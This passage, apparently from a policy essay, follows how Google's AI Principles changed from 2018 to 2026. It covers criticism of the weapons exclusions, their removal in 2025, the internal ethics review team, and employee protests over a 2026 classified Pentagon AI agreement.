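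| Make the policy clear | Left "principal purpose", "directly" and "accepted norms" undefined |
| Enforce it | Promised that the Principles would govern decisions, but named no reviewer and no penalty in the text |
| Bind Google's contractors as well | Made promises only for itself |
| Rule out "warfare technology" | Ruled out weapons and technology that mainly serves to injure people, and kept other military work |
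| Rule it out for ever | Declared "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" |

The largest difference is between "warfare technology" and weapons. An army needs recruits, training and secure networks to fight, and Google offered to help with all of them. The employees had also objected to military surveillance with potentially lethal outcomes, even when it broke no international norm.

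A later version of Google's *AI Principles* made it plainer that the exclusions might not be permanent, adding beneath them, "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

In other respects Google went further than the petition. Its principles included standards on bias, privacy and scientific quality, which the employees had not asked for, and the exclusions on surveillance and human rights applied to every customer, including police forces and private companies.

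### Praise, and the call for outside review

Ryan Calo, a professor of technology law at the University of Washington, welcomed the exclusions. "The clear statement that they won't facilitate violence or totalitarian surveillance is meaningful," he tweeted. Asaro thought the pledge on weapons was "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, but he also wanted Google to work with the United Nations against autonomous weapons. One Google employee told Gizmodo that the Principles were "a hollow PR statement", and another called them a good start.

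EFF recommended that other technology companies consider adopting similar guidelines. Its main reservation was that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review, without which the public would have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". EFF recognised that companies commonly police themselves this way, but argued that the stakes in AI were high enough to justify outside review with at least some public accountability.

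Human-rights specialists made similar requests. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, published in The Conversation, asked for independent oversight and for human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a product may affect people's rights. *Google*, by the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, called the Principles a "welcome starting point" but criticised their vague language and weak accountability.

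These critics had a good case. Two honest reviewers could read the weapons exclusion and reach opposite decisions on Maven, so who reviewed a project mattered as much as the wording. Outside review would have had drawbacks, since customers, especially military ones, expect confidentiality. But Google could have published its reasoning in selected cases without opening every contract to outsiders.

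### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole section on applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, presented the new Principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, without mentioning the removal. When the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

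Three "core tenets" replaced the seven objectives and the four exclusions. "Bold Innovation" is about using AI to help people, drive economic progress and enable scientific breakthroughs. "Responsible Development and Deployment" commits Google to pursuing AI responsibly from design through release and later changes. "Collaborative Progress, Together" is about learning from others and building technology they can use.

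Google kept parts of the 2018 text in softer form but did not replace the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. It retained the balancing test, under which it would develop applications where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", a phrase that appears in Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons*. International law and human rights also remained, but as something for Google to align its work with through "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", no longer as grounds for refusing a project. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that the company would consider whether a project needed bespoke research or relied on widely available technology, which recalls the 2018 factors on uniqueness and involvement.

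Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the revision. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users. The G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, among others, had published common frameworks, and Google had learned more about the risks. Manyika and Hassabis also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They said that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

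The growth of AI and the arrival of common frameworks are reasons to update a document from 2018, but they have little to do with weapons, and Manyika and Hassabis did not point to any rule on weapons in those frameworks. The passage on competition comes closest to a justification. Someone who believes that democracies must lead in AI, including for their own defence, may well conclude that a leading American company should not refuse weapons work, but Manyika and Hassabis did not draw that conclusion in writing. Hassabis had signed the 2017 letter warning the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, and he and Manyika did not explain in the post what had changed since.

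Human Rights Watch objected that Google had replaced explicit prohibitions with a promise to "align with" human rights without explaining how. The organisation's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew how far Google had followed the old rules, but pointed out that employees had at least been able to cite them when they challenged a project. It concluded that voluntary guidelines could not replace enforceable law. It slightly overstated the old pledge by describing it as a refusal of any AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, when Google had refused only surveillance that violated accepted norms.

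Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai on 19 February (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They complained that the new language was too vague to show which technologies Google would or would not develop. They asked why Google had dropped the limits and whether it was already developing or deploying anything that could count as a weapon. They also asked Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before developing any AI that conflicted with the 2018 Principles, and requested written answers by 7 March.

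## The review team under Jen Gennai and what remained of it by 2026

Google deliberately kept the AI Principles general so they would still apply as technology and circumstances changed. This meant someone had to decide what they meant for each project. Six months after publishing them, Google acknowledged that this took careful judgement, especially when two principles conflicted.

Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to review projects under the AI Principles. According to her Google staff biography, she had led user research in Trust and Safety, the part of Google that fights abuse of its services, and had founded a team that tested products for fairness. Google reported in 2021 that the new team drew on specialists from across the company but began with only half a dozen full-time employees.

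### The three tiers

In December 2018 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced a formal structure for reviewing new projects, products and deals. It consisted of three groups:

- The Responsible Innovation team ran daily operations and made the initial assessments. Its members, some of them part-time, included user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers.
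- Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its applications.
- A council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases, including decisions that affected several products.

Google later added committees for particular businesses. By 2021 Google Cloud had one for its AI products and another for early-stage deals for custom AI. The second had four senior executives, who all had to agree. A contract like Maven, for which Google trained models to the military's requirements, would probably have gone to the deal committee.

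The top council drew its members from Google's product, research and business executives, so people with a stake in the company's sales made the final decisions on the hardest cases.

### A review from start to finish

Google's one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. In 2020, Google described an example involving text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice.

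A review starts when a team asks for advice or when the reviewers pick up a project from the research papers and product ideas they monitor. The reviewers then identify the principles that apply. For text-to-speech, these were the objectives on social benefit, accountability and privacy, and the exclusion on overall harm.

In the analysis, the reviewers estimate the scale of the benefits and harms and look for precedents. For text-to-speech, they built on their earlier review of academic research. They weighed the benefits, which included better interfaces and greater accessibility, against the risk that someone would imitate a real person's voice to deceive or defame.

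Because the decision would affect many products, the reviewers consulted a group of senior technical and business leaders. The group recommended text-to-speech for Google's own products but refused to let Google open-source the models, since anyone could then have used them to make convincing fake recordings of real people, known as deepfakes.

The adjustments, which were conditions of approval, required products to obtain the user's consent and include privacy and security measures on the device. Google could enforce these conditions in its own products but not on a model that others had downloaded, which explains the two different decisions about the same technology.

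The comparison with case law is limited because outsiders could not check whether Google's new decisions followed its earlier ones, as they can with a court's judgments. Courts publish their reasons, while Google published summaries of a few cases it chose itself.

### The early decisions

By December 2018 the team had completed more than 100 reviews. Most of the projects raised no conflict with the Principles. One such project added guidance on inclusive machine learning to Cloud AutoML, a service customers use to train their own models. Google did not publish enough to show whether the high pass rate meant that most of its work was harmless or that teams with riskier projects were slower to submit them.

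The reviewers asked for changes to some projects, including research on lip-reading software, known as visual speech recognition. The software could help people with disabilities, but it could also reveal what people are saying in silent surveillance video. Google said it had modified the work to describe how the software could help people and the limitations that made misuse less likely. The researchers seem to have mostly changed how they presented their work.

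Facial recognition was a harder decision, because Google gave up possible sales. A general-purpose API would have let customers add face recognition to almost any product. Google Cloud's reviewers proposed withholding it until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions, and the executive council agreed. Google described this in 2018 as holding off, but by 2020 was presenting it as a decision not to sell the technology. It later released a restricted tool for recognising celebrities, after the non-profit BSR assessed the effects on human rights.

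Google Cloud also turned down work on creditworthiness. In 2019 its product committee concluded that software for judging borrowers, built with the data then available, could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee confirmed this in 2020, its sister committee declined many individual deals, and Cloud then paused development of custom credit AI until it could reduce the risks. These accounts all come from Google, but they describe the company turning down business, which would be unlikely if the review process existed only for show.

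### JEDI and the Maven handover

On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract. According to Fortune, the company was uncertain whether the contract would fit the AI Principles, and it objected to the Pentagon's plan to give all the work to one supplier. The first reason is credible, because a military customer can run almost anything on a general-purpose cloud. But Google was also unlikely to win, so it may have used the Principles to withdraw with dignity. Fortune did not report what part, if any, the reviewers played. Some critics asked why Google applied the Principles to JEDI but not to Dragonfly, the censored search engine it was developing for China.

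As Google's Maven contract ended, the reviewers had to decide whether the technology company taking over the work could run some of it on Google's cloud. According to The Intercept, Walker told employees in a 2019 email that the internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. The vendor would use an off-the-shelf "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services".

The military's purpose had not changed, since the new company was still analysing drone video for the Pentagon, but Google's engineers would no longer train models for the military. The company could also have rented similar computers from Amazon or Microsoft. The reviewers apparently gave great weight to two of the four factors in the seventh objective, the uniqueness of the technology and the nature of Google's involvement. This is a defensible reading of the Principles, though it would not have satisfied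 employees who had asked Google to stay out of warfare. Walker did not say which parts of the work would run on Google's machines or what Google would earn from them.

### The limits of the reviews

Every project at Google had to pass a privacy review, but advice on the AI Principles was optional for most teams, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024). Gennai argued that early reviews paid for themselves by preventing costly ethical breaches. That argument may persuade a careful team, but a team in a hurry has the most reason to ignore it. In 2021 Google tightened the rule for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its executive council decided that research could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review.

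The reviewers were also Google's own staff, although EFF and others had asked for independent oversight. Google replied by consulting outsiders such as BSR and, from 2020, a group of academics and community advocates who met its staff every quarter. They could advise but not overrule anyone. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to consider questions such as facial recognition (VentureBeat, 2019). It dissolved the council little more than a week later, after employees protested one member's appointment.

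Reviewers could approve a tool without knowing everything that people would do with it. An official had conceded in the 2018 report on Gadgets 360 that Google could not track each use, and its right to block customers helped little unless it knew what they were doing. Withholding a tool, as Google did with the text-to-speech models, was more reliable.

### Growth, and the split of 2024

In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents the move as a way to centralise governance across all products. Wired reported that some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users.

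The team could still stop a product that year. Reviewers found that Imagen, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, could produce deepfakes and demeaning stereotypes. Google at first blocked pictures of people even in internal tests, and employees complained because rival programs allowed such pictures. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could reliably detect and block the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people that weren't photorealistic. It still decided not to release Imagen to the public at that stage, partly because the program tended to draw people with lighter skin.

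In 2023 the team conducted more than 500 reviews, including one of Bard, Google's first public chatbot. After a review, Google limited Bard's use of personal pronouns so that people would be less likely to treat it as human.

Gennai left her role as director in January 2024. Four people familiar with the changes told Wired that the company had split her team of about 30. A spokesperson said that 90 percent of the staff would move to Trust and Safety and the rest would stay where they were. That left about three people in the original unit. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist in AI ethics, left Google the same month.

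Google said the move would "strengthen and scale" the work by bringing it closer to the staff who already reviewed products. The claim was plausible, since nobody appears to have lost a job and hundreds of other employees worked on AI oversight. But the spokesperson would not explain how AI Principles reviews would work afterward, and some of Wired's sources had not been told. Responsibility for reviewing the most advanced models, including Google's main family, Gemini, had already moved to a council inside Google DeepMind, the lab formed by merging DeepMind with Google Brain.

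Some form of ethics review survived both the split and the removal of the exclusions in 2025. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records indicating that an internal ethics review preceded the decision. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

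### Gemini on classified networks

Google signed an agreement for classified military work on 27 April 2026, about eleven weeks after leaving the contest. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described it as an amendment to an existing contract. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" on networks that handle work including mission planning and weapons targeting.

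According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. But under the deal Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that kept the government from doing something lawful. He also thought the agreement lacked a surveillance guarantee that OpenAI seemed to have obtained, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

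More than 600 employees had asked Pichai in a letter on the day of the signing to refuse the deal. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their argument that the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harms was "to reject any classified workloads". They asked for more than a ban on weapons because Google's staff cannot see what a customer does on a secret network. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

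Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had tried to get better terms. In February he collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and in the following weeks wrote a 25-page proposal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the proposal, which would have required human control over each use of force, barred AI profiling of people who were not already under investigation, and created a seven-member body to advise on defence contracts. Demis Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never sent him an assessment. Turner resigned after Google signed. He acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, but he published a generic version of the proposal.

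Other resignations followed. A Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned over the Pentagon agreement and Google's cloud contract with Israel. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, and said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

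Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. It said it was providing API access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms and remained committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons. Walker wrote to employees that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

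The point about commercial models resembles the reasoning of 2019, when reviewers let the Maven vendor use an ordinary Google service. But Walker stressed at the time that the vendor would get basic computing and none of Google's AI. In 2026 Google was providing the AI itself, and it promised to adjust its safeguards for this customer.

### Why the staff had less leverage

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said that after Maven, Google closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, where the 2018 protest had spread. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them about it.

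Refusing the Pentagon had also become more dangerous for Google. After Anthropic, a rival AI developer, would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Google had faced no comparable penalty when it gave up Maven.

The employees still had some influence. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Dean and other Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the officials' doubts. Turner believed that Dean, who would be hard to replace, might have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, but there is no public sign that he made such a threat.

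Neither Google's statements nor the reporting on the agreement mentions an AI Principles review of it. Google seldom discloses its reviews, so one may have taken place, but the only documented ethics review of a Pentagon project that year was of the drone contest. Hassabis said in an interview that Google's principles had not changed, because the benefits of a project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objected that nobody at Google could make that comparison for a contract covering any lawful purpose, because the Pentagon would not tell the company how it was using Gemini.
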